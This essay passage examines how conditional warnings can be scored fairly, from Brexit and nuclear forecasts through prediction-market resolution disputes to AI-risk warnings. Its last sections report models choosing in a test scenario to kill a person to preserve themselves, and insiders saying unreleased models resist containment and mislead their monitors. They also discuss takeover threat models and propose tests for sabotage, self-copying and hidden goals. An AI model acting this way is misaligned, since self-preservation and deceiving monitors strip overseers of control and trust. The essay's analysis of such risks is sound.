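The critics' case is also incomplete, because the 3.6% was a comparison with a Britain that had voted to remain, which nobody can observe. *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (2019), by Benjamin Born and colleagues, estimates how that Britain would have performed by combining data from other countries whose economies had moved like Britain's before the vote. It puts the loss of output at 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018. If that is about right, the Treasury was wrong about the recession and exaggerated the loss, but it was right that the vote would reduce output.

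The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* reviews the processes behind the figures. The auditors did not try to settle whether the failed assumptions explain why no recession followed, and economists who disagreed about Brexit were likely to disagree about that too.

### C. P. Snow's ten years

In a December 1960 speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, printed the next month in *Science* as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said the world faced a choice. It could restrict nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them, which Snow admitted would involve risks. Without a test agreement, Snow said, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would speed up, more countries would join in, and China and several others would have bombs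 within six years. Snow warned that in that case, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," and called this a certainty.

No nuclear weapon went off in war or by accident in the following ten years. Whether that counts against the warner depends on how much of his condition was met.

| Part of the condition | What had happened by the end of 1970 |
|---|---|
| No agreement on tests | A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but the superpowers went on testing underground |
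| A faster arms race | American and Soviet stockpiles grew from about 20,000 warheads to about 38,000 |
| More countries with bombs | China tested one in 1964, and Israel had probably built some by the late 1960s |

A defender can point to the 1963 treaty and call the warning void. A critic can answer that Snow wanted a test ban only as a first token of restraint, and that the restraint did not follow. The two superpowers didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

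Snow's speech helps somewhat in judging whether his condition was met, because he explained why he expected explosions. He argued that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. The number of weapons nearly doubled, so the treaty doesn't explain why none of them exploded by accident. The treaty is a better excuse when it comes to the number of states, which grew more slowly than he had feared, perhaps partly because of the treaty. Most of his condition seems to have been met.

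Because Snow claimed certainty, he gets the worst possible score if the condition occurred and no penalty if the treaty voided the warning.

He could also argue that he was almost right. Less than a month after the speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The accident is evidence that the danger was serious, and it would help defend an estimate that the chance of an explosion was 30%, but not a claim that one was certain.

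### "Adequate" and "reckless"

Historians can check some conditions by counting warheads and reading treaties, but many other warnings have evaluative conditions, which use words such as "adequate", "responsible" or "reckless". To decide whether such a condition was met, a scorekeeper needs both the facts and a standard for judging them.

Suppose the inspector had said that the dam would probably fail unless the owner repaired it adequately. The owner seals the foundation but leaves the spillway cracked. Everyone may agree on what he did and still disagree about whether it was adequate. The owner may accept a 1 in 100 chance of collapse each year for an old dam, while the people who live below it want a chance closer to 1 in 10,000. More facts about the repair won't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

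"Adequate" can also mean adequate to prevent the collapse. The warning then can't turn out false, because any repair that doesn't prevent the collapse counts as inadequate, and if the dam stands, the repair was adequate and the warning doesn't apply. The inspector has said only that the dam will fall unless someone does enough to keep it up. A warner can switch from the first meaning to this one without noticing, and the phrase "adequate alignment" makes the same switch easy in warnings about AI.

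"Reckless" should be safer, since it normally describes a decision given what the person knew at the time. A drunk driver who gets home unharmed was still reckless. But people find it hard to ignore the result. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants to judge a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only about a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should take the precaution. Among those told that the city had not taken it and a flood had followed, more than half judged the city negligent.

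A whole profession can also shift its standard. Earman and Roberts ask what would stop scientists from tacitly changing what counts as an interfering factor as new data come in, as critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. They think this danger disappears only if scientists can state what a law claims before testing it, without vague escape clauses.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange answers that specialists share an understanding of which disturbances matter, even if they never list them all. A disturbance matters if it happens often enough, and has large enough effects, to spoil predictions for the purpose at hand. An economist, for example, needn't mention that a comet might hit the earth. This works where the specialists agree and have many cases to learn from. A warner and her critics usually have only one case, and they are often arguing because they disagree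 about which disturbances matter.

### What judging by the outcome does to scores

Judging that depends on the outcome distorts a forecaster's incentives as well as her record. Suppose the owners of many dams make half-hearted repairs, and judges decide each time whether the dam counts as unrepaired. They call it unrepaired 90% of the time when it fails and 30% of the time when it stands. The warning gets a Brier score if they call the dam unrepaired and is void otherwise.

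Let p be the forecaster's belief that such a dam will fail and q the probability she reports. Her expected loss is

0.9p(1 − q)² + 0.3(1 − p)q².

The loss is smallest when

q = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)).

If she believes 50%, her best report is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. The judges have in effect multiplied her odds by three, because they are three times as likely to score a failure as a survival. The same happens at other levels of belief:

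| What she believes | Her best report |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |

The Brier score is still proper, but it now rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that the dam fails, given that the judges will later call it unrepaired.

Over 100 such dams with a true risk of 50%, the judges would be expected to score 45 failures and 15 survivals, so 75% of the "unrepaired" dams in the published record would have failed. An honest forecaster who said 50% every time would have an average loss of 0.25 and would appear to have understated the danger. One who said 75% every time would have an average loss of 0.19 and would appear perfectly calibrated.

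Judges who favour the critics' side would do the reverse. If they called the dam unrepaired 30% of the time after a failure and 90% of the time after a survival, someone who believes 50% would do best to report 25%. Reporting what she believes is best only when the two rates are equal, as they should be if the judges don't know the outcome.

In the extreme case, the judges call the dam unrepaired only when it fails. This happens when they take "adequate" repair to mean repair that prevents the harm. The second term of the expected loss then disappears, so the warner's best report is 100% whatever she believes. Even if she privately puts the risk at 1%, she can report that failure is certain and never be penalized.

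Even unbiased judges can end up scoring only the warnings that came true. Suppose the dam's repair records have burned, and before the spring there was an even chance that the owner had done the work. An unrepaired dam has an 80% chance of failing and a repaired one 10%. If the dam fails, the chance that it was unrepaired rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. If it stands, the chance falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%. A judge who picks the likelier answer will say "unrepaired" after every failure and "repaired" after every survival. Each verdict is reasonable, but the warning gets a score only when the dam fails. To avoid this, the judges would need evidence about the repair other than whether the dam is still standing.

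## Can rules or panels settle whether the condition was met?

Rules or panels can usually settle whether the condition was met if the warner and her critics choose the rules and the judge beforehand, and if the condition describes something a stranger could check. Forecasting sites, betting markets and AI companies have tried written criteria, votes, expert panels and thresholds set in advance to decide whether an event occurred, sometimes with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

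### Written criteria and cancelled questions

Metaculus administrators follow the text of a question's resolution criteria as closely as they can and ignore the background notes if the two conflict. When readers could reasonably interpret the text in different ways, any answer would be unfair to some of them, so the administrators may cancel the question.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for cancelled questions. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can tell what happened, perhaps because reports conflict or a data source has closed. "Annulled" means that what happened is clear but the question doesn't fit it. The question of whether the owner repaired the dam would be ambiguous if the repair records had burned, and annulled if the crew did some grouting in January but "repair" had no agreed meaning. Metaculus doesn't score either kind, just as it doesn't score the unused branch of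 a conditional pair.

Metaculus also warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No. In practice they can only resolve Yes or be annulled, which biases the record. A warning that the dam will fail unless its owner repairs it "adequately" has the same fault if "adequately" means well enough to prevent the failure.

Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, uses a single result, N/A, for every kind of cancellation, and it reverses all the trades. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the Manifold user dreev argues that N/A should be a last resort because it can hide cheating. Suppose someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If they arrive, he wins. If they don't, he points out that he never said the aliens had to be extraterrestrial, starts a debate about fairness and proposes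 giving everyone their money back.

dreev suggests that N/A may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way things turned out. Cancellation then does little harm to incentives. At an annulment rate of 8%, a forecaster who exaggerates still pays 92% of the usual expected penalty. But if cancellations mostly follow one result, forecasters do best to lean towards the other, as they did when judges knew whether the dam had failed.

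The prospect of a refund also gives people a reason to keep quiet about unclear wording. One commenter describes a trader who spots an ambiguity, bets on whichever reading pays better, and plans to demand an N/A resolution if the market's creator disagrees. Metaculus discourages this by requiring stronger evidence for complaints that nobody raised while the question was open.

Resolving a market as N/A refunds its traders, but *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* points out that this can be very bad for people who trade across several markets. Suppose a trader pays 40 cents for Yes in one market and 50 cents for No in another market on the same event. One of the two bets should pay $1, for a sure profit of 10 cents. If the event happens but the first market resolves N/A, she gets her 40 cents back and loses the 50 cents she spent on No.

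Many of these arguments start because nobody wrote the condition down. The racehorse Forte dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. One Manifold user thought a market on whether he would win should end in N/A, because people had been betting on how he would do if he ran. Another thought the answer was clearly No. Adding "if he runs" to the question would have settled the dispute.

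### Language models as judges

Most questions don't cause a dispute, but someone still has to look up the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models for this. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and in January 2026 three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answers. When their answers differed, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an additional opinion.

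An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

Two of the system's four mistakes were failures to annul a question. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, all because the necessary data were unavailable, and the system annulled only one of those. Across the full set, the system annulled five. If the expert's rate held throughout, about 45 should have been annulled, so the system usually answered Yes or No even when a question had no valid answer.

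The models also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. A lack of headlines is good evidence that the United States did not attack Greenland, but weak evidence about whether it added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Gemini got the sanctions question wrong. Many warnings have conditions of this kind, such as an owner's failure to repair a dam.

These questions were also unusually clear, because the system kept only those of its 14,073 drafts that other models rated highly on criteria including clarity and ease of checking. Accuracy would probably be lower for a condition containing "adequate" or "reckless", although newer models should do better than those tested. In any case, using models saves a lot of expert time. The expert needed 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, so the final set would take about 325 hours.

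### Polymarket's votes

Polymarket leaves its disputes to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the answer. Polymarket's *Resolution* gives the steps:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone else has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a challenge, someone makes a new proposal, which people can also challenge.
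4. If they do, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to present evidence on the chat service Discord.
5. UMA's token holders vote for about 48 hours. They can choose either side, rule that it is too early to say, or split the market so that every ticket pays 50 cents.

The winner of a challenge gets their bond back and half of the loser's. A disputed case takes four to six days in total. UMA used to accept a simple majority, but now requires 65% agreement and holds another round if the vote falls short.

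In June 2026 this procedure was used to decide what "permanent" meant. Traders had exchanged more than $345 million in contracts on when the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal". For an agreement to count, the rules required it to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to use equivalent language. Temporary agreements did not count.

The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) describes the argument over the contract with a 15 June deadline. The two governments had announced a memorandum of understanding by then. Traders who had bet on Yes cited President Trump's statement that the deal was complete and Iran's confirmation that the two sides had finalised the memorandum. Traders who had bet on No answered that the memorandum provided for a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's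 nuclear programme and the sanctions to later talks. Two days after the deadline, Trump said that the United States would resume bombing if he didn't like the memorandum.

The rules were about what the agreement said, so Trump's later threat should not determine whether the condition was met. But a 60-day ceasefire is hard to describe as a definite end to hostilities. By 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes, with voting still open. Struct's *Will Trump physically sign US x Iran deal* (2026) soon showed Yes trading at 100%.

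That near-unanimity doesn't prove that the wording was clear. Under the voting system UMA introduced in 2023, people who vote against the final majority lose some tokens to those who vote with it. A voter therefore does best by predicting how the others will read the rules, much as forecasters do under reciprocal scoring. The votes may also reflect few independent opinions. *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that nine wallets held more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes. Their owners are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check whether they have also bet on the answer. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate the process.

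In another dispute that month, over the word "sell", traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. Some argued that it had sold in time but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing only after the deadline. The Block reports that the vote still went to No. The same problem would arise if the dam's owner finished the repair in February but produced no proof until April, so an agreement has to specify whether the event or the evidence must come before the deadline.

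Naming an outside source in the rules doesn't prevent every dispute either. One Polymarket contract depends on activity in bitcoin wallets that the analysis firm Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's inventor. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported on 6 December 2026 that traders had challenged two proposals to settle it as Yes.

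### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with an even vaguer condition. Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the condition through its versions. Under a 2023 agreement that the press later uncovered, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a company could earn that much with systems that fall well short of the charter's definition.

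In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end revenue sharing between the companies. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Both companies therefore had a large financial interest in the answer, which was a good reason to ask outsiders. But the panel could rule only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

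The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison and the Microsoft specialist Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies.

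There is no sign that the panel ever ruled on anything, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The companies eventually dropped the condition, which they would have had to argue about, and used dates and a sum of money instead.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A company can also define a dangerous level of capability before any model reaches it, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

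A critic could still dispute how much protection makes a target well defended. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite it.

If OpenAI rated a model Critical, the rating would be fairly believable because it would create work for the company. The framework requires stronger safeguards for Critical models, even during development. For the same reason, a decision that a model falls short of the threshold is less believable unless outsiders have also tested the model.

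### How the methods compare

| | Clarity | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria on Metaculus | Good if a public source gives the answer; about 8% of questions annulled | The site's administrators decide | Minutes to resolve, but more work to write |
| Token vote on Polymarket | Written rules, but voters decide what disputed words mean | Doubtful, with anonymous voters and concentrated voting power | Bonds of about $750 and four to six days |
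| AGI panel | No published definition | Outside experts, but only after OpenAI made a declaration | Unknown |
| "Critical" threshold | Published definition with some loose terms | OpenAI judges its own models | Specialist testing |

When anyone can observe the condition, written criteria and a named judge are the simplest reliable choice. A condition that takes expertise to check needs a published threshold and a tester who doesn't work for either side. Votes by token holders are quick and nearly always produce an answer, but a warner and a critic would have little reason to trust strangers who may have bet on the outcome.

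### An agreement for the dam

To avoid arguing in June about what counted as a repair, the inspector and a critic who thinks the dam is sound can sign an agreement in October, when neither knows what the owner will do or whether the dam will hold.

They begin by replacing the word "repaired" with measurements. The foundation counts as repaired if less than two litres of water a second seep through it when the reservoir is within a metre of full. The spillway counts as repaired if it has no crack wider than five millimetres. Both tests apply on 1 March, and the warning is void if the reservoir is more than a metre below full that day. The inspector's forecast has to allow for anything that happens later, including a decision to lower the reservoir in April. The harm is a collapse between 2 March and 31 May.

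Before signing, each of them separately applies the tests to a dozen invented cases, such as a January grouting job that halves the seepage. They rewrite any test on which their results differ. The numbers won't cover everything the inspector means by a sound dam, since a foundation could pass the seepage test and still have a hidden cavity. If that worries her, she should ask for another test in October.

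They also name a judge and a substitute, and split the fee equally. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was still unclear near the end of 2021 how the bet should resolve, and an arbiter had to settle what the words meant. For its most important questions, Metaculus avoids this by naming a person or group, called a Resolution Council, in the criteria.

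The dam's judge should be an engineer with no ties to the inspector, the critic or the owner. She takes the measurements on 1 March and publishes her ruling that evening. If someone later finds an error, she can correct it using evidence about the dam's state on 1 March, but she can't infer that state from whether the dam fell.

The owner may do only half the job, so the inspector and the critic each give a probability of collapse for every combination of repairs:

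| State of the dam on 1 March | Inspector | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part repaired | 80% | 30% |
| Only the spillway repaired | 65% | 25% |
| Only the foundation repaired | 35% | 10% |
| Both repaired | 3% | 2% |

The judge picks the row that applies, and the other three are void. If the owner has sealed the foundation but left the spillway cracked, the inspector's Brier loss is 0.12 if the dam stands and 0.42 if it fails. The critic's losses are 0.01 and 0.81. Neither can claim afterwards that the partial repair counted as a full repair or as no repair.

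dreev suggests a different compromise for events that partly happened, which is to settle the market at a figure such as 75% Yes. That could work for the harm, for example if part of the dam gives way. It works less well for the condition. Suppose the judge can't tell whether the foundation meets the test, thinks the first and third rows equally likely, and gives each half the score. An inspector who expected this would do best to report 57.5% in both rows, although she believes 80% and 35%. It is better to leave the warning unscored, which favours neither side as long as the judge decides before anyone knows whether the dam will hold.

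The agreement also needs a default. If the judge hasn't ruled by midnight on 1 March, perhaps because the owner has locked the gate, the condition counts as unmet and the warning is void. The inspector can issue a new warning for the following spring, but she can't carry the old one forward. A deadline is even more important when the condition isn't tied to a season, because otherwise the warner can claim for decades that it hasn't been met yet.

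## How far can warnings about advanced AI be scored today?

A scorekeeper can't yet score the catastrophes that warnings about advanced AI predict, because the best-known warnings are about systems that nobody seems to have built. But a scorekeeper can already check some clauses of the warnings' conditions, and some of the reasoning behind the warnings implies predictions about current models that can be scored today.

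### Three warnings, clause by clause

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one of the earliest warnings in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. He argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing their goals.

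Omohundro predicts tendencies rather than a disaster, which makes his warning the easiest of the three to test. But he sets no threshold for "sufficiently advanced", so if a system shows no drive to protect itself, a defender can say it isn't advanced enough yet. "Of any design" makes the warning easier to refute, since one advanced design without the drives would count against it. "Unless explicitly counteracted" exempts most commercial models, because companies train them not to misbehave. However, a company could deliberately create the condition by training two copies of a model to pursue long tasks, leaving the usual safety training out of one, and counting how often each tries to avoid being shut down.

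There is already some evidence for Omohundro's prediction. In a hypothetical scenario constructed by the AI company Anthropic, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such harmful behaviour is rare and typically human. If the models learned it by imitating people, Omohundro's prediction would be right, but not for the reason he gave, which is that goal-seeking systems benefit from surviving.

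In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that AI systems would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held:

- Companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without pausing before a model could defeat all of humanity.
- One training method is enough to produce models that can advance science and technology by themselves. It consists of giving a large model many kinds of tasks and rewarding results that people or automatic measures rate highly.
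- Companies make a "naive safety effort", meaning that they work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

"More likely than not" is vague, but it rules out probabilities below 50%. Cotra said she made the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them, so a critic who shows that companies were more careful than she assumed has not refuted her.

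Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most extreme of the three warnings in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, repeats the book's central claim that if anyone "builds an artificial superintelligence" with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die.

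*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes two descriptions of superintelligence. The first is a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and the second is a system that is "smarter than humanity collectively". A system could meet the first without meeting the second. The warning also has no deadline, so if people were still alive ten years after someone built a superintelligence, a defender could say the harm was still coming.

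The most informative recent report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models is Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). It draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Mills adds that these models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that warns about AI, also treats superintelligence as still to come. In July, it proposed delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

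| Clause | Status in late 2026 | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro: sufficiently advanced | Disputed, because he gave no threshold and Barnett and colleagues think the supposed signs are rare | A level of ability that both sides name before testing |
| Omohundro: drives not counteracted | Unmet for most commercial models, by the companies' own account of their safety training | Tests on copies without safety training |
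| Cotra: racing forward | Disputed; training continues, but Mills reports one delay and arguments about stopping | Whether companies pause before a model passes an agreed test of danger |
| Cotra: the training method is enough | Disputed; Mills reports major results in mathematics, but with people involved | Models that advance several sciences without human direction |
| Cotra: naive safety effort | Disputed between the companies and many of their employees, according to Mills | An outside audit of the methods each company uses |
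| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence | Unmet, according to Mills | A model that beats the best specialists at almost every mental task |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: current techniques | Met if today's companies get there by today's methods | Whether engineers still produce the model by automatic training instead of designing its reasoning |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: present understanding | Met for now; Kraus calls modern chatbots "fundamentally opaque" | Whether researchers can predict behaviour in new situations from a model's internal workings |

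No warning in the table has a condition that everyone agrees is fully met, so none can get a called-off score yet. They aren't void either, because nobody has set a date by which the conditions must occur.

The phrase "anything remotely like" makes the last warning easier to score because it covers so many techniques that Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't easily excuse a failure by pointing to a small improvement in training. "Present understanding" leaves more room for excuses, since researchers learn something about these models every month. If humanity survived a superintelligence, a defender could say that understanding had improved enough by then.

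### Defining "adequate alignment"

Many people state the warning more loosely than any of these authors, saying that scaling AI without adequate alignment will end in catastrophe. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. If "adequate" alignment means whatever prevents the catastrophe, the warning is circular, as with "adequate" repair of the dam.

Even Cotra's careful account leaves some room for judging whether the warning's condition was met by looking at the outcome. She names two kinds of method that would go beyond a naive effort. One is to train a model on its internal computation as well as its behaviour, and an auditor could check whether a company does this. The other is to use advanced forms of oversight, such as having AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge their answers. But Cotra counts these forms of oversight only if they "strongly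 and reliably" allow supervisors to keep up with the model. Without a separate test of that, someone who gave the warning could infer from the absence of a takeover that supervisors had kept up.

A definition avoids the circle if it relies on tests that a model passes or fails before anyone knows what will follow. For example, a warner and a critic could agree that a model's alignment is adequate if outside testers find all of the following before the company puts it to work, even internally:

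1. The model gets 3,000 realistic chances to disable its monitoring, copy itself elsewhere or sabotage its work, and takes none of them.
2. It behaves no worse when it has good reason to think that nobody is watching.
3. One team secretly trains hidden goals into ten copies of the model, and a second team identifies at least nine of the goals.
4. The company's monitors catch at least 99% of the sabotage that testers plant.

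The parties can negotiate the numbers. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving at each opportunity, it would get through 3,000 independent opportunities without misbehaving only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean result makes a higher rate unlikely. But at that rate, a model with 10 million such opportunities a day could still misbehave up to 10,000 times a day, so the parties may want a stricter test for a widely used model.

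Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that a dangerous model could pass all four tests. They may be right, but that isn't a reason to reject the definition. The tests only determine which forecast is due, and each person can still say how dangerous a model would be after passing. Suppose three people forecast the chance of a catastrophe within two years of the first use of a model that beats the best specialists in almost every field:

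| | Warner who distrusts the tests | Warner who trusts them | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails the tests | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| Model passes the tests | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

Both warners would sign a petition against "scaling without adequate alignment", but they disagree almost completely about a model that passes. The first is warning against building the system at all, and the word "adequate" adds very little to her claim.

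"Scaling" needs a definition too. An ability threshold seems better than a computing power threshold, because companies can make models more capable without using more computing power. The parties also have to say whether a model counts once a company has trained it, once staff start using it, or only once the public can use it.

### The same quiet years

Suppose that by the end of 2029 companies have trained several more generations of models, many researchers have called the alignment inadequate, and no catastrophe has occurred. A critic will say that the condition was met and the warning failed. The warner can answer that no model had become dangerous enough, or that the alignment must have been adequate after all. Either answer voids the warning by denying that its condition was met. She would be very unlikely to raise these doubts after a catastrophe, so her judgment of the condition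 depends on the outcome, which biases her record.

Her first answer may be correct, but how much her score suffers depends on what she forecast beforehand. Suppose she had put the chance that someone would build a dangerous enough model by 2029 at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe by then if they did at 90%. Her probability of no catastrophe should have been 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. A critic who put that probability at 99% gains on her by a factor of 99/46, or about 2.2. If she had put the chance of such a model at only 5%, her probability of no catastrophe would have been 95.5%, and the critic would gain almost nothing.

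Years that pass without the danger appearing count against a warner who expected it soon, but hardly at all against one who expected it in 2045. A warner who never gave a date can later claim whichever position suits her. This is another reason to ask for a probability of the condition along with the warning.

Critics can also read too much into a lack of observed bad behaviour. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove every kind of bad behaviour that a company knows how to test for. She thinks that if a model tried to seize control and failed, punishing the attempt in training would probably make the model more patient. She and her critics therefore both predict improving test results, so those results do little to show which view is right. The second and third tests in the list above would be more useful, because they look for differences that ordinary training might hide.

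Both sides can cite one event from 2026 as support. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. According to Kraus, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, by the time its training ends. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has now proved it using an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. A warner can say that AI has reached the level of the story, while a critic can reply that Claude hasn't taken over the world and that its developer is holding this version back, whereas Sable's developer did no real safety testing. The event can't be scored for either side because the story gave no probabilities.

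### A condition whose status and name both moved

A company that releases a model implies that it is safe enough to release, and critics could use that as rough evidence that current models are adequately aligned. Mills weakens this argument, at least for the strongest models. According to her sources, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The sources say that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or mislead their monitors about it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

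Unnamed employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so it's hard to tell how widespread these views are. But the companies' replies fit part of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

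If these models stay inside the companies, a warning about releasing inadequately aligned models is void, but a warning about training them may already be due. As with the dams, there would also be a selection problem, because people would judge the warnings by the models on the public record, which would mainly be ones their developers considered safe.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), but left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

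The order clearly did not fulfill Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, but it could affect how forecasting questions resolve. If a question written in 2025 was to resolve Yes when a US agency reported using superintelligence, an administrator who read it literally might now have to resolve it Yes because of an office chatbot. A question about superintelligence should therefore quote the definition it relies on, with a date, instead of deferring to whatever an institution later calls superintelligence.

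### Is the warning unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the book's claim about what current training methods produce should predict something about current models. If it predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before taking the book seriously. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

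Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same doubt could be raised about anyone's friendly behaviour. For example, a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's language models and then insisting that their theory had always been compatible with these models.

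In a reply to Barnett and colleagues' essay, the blogger S.K. notes that no known model could take over the world or survive without people. A model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence that models lack such goals. A reader who commented on a copy of the essay similarly said there are good reasons to expect the relevant behaviour only in very capable systems.

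Yudkowsky and Soares develop this into a general argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website. They argue that engineers can safely test an AI only before it is able to kill everyone, but its alignment has to work afterwards. If you tested whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of a small town, he might behave well because the townspeople were watching and could still stop him. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real chance. Any conclusion about the later system depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested that theory.

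A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that AI that is safe to study differs from AI that is too powerful to stop, but asks whether the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between the two. Barnett and colleagues make the same objection with the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage of this kind, in which people can find and fix problems.

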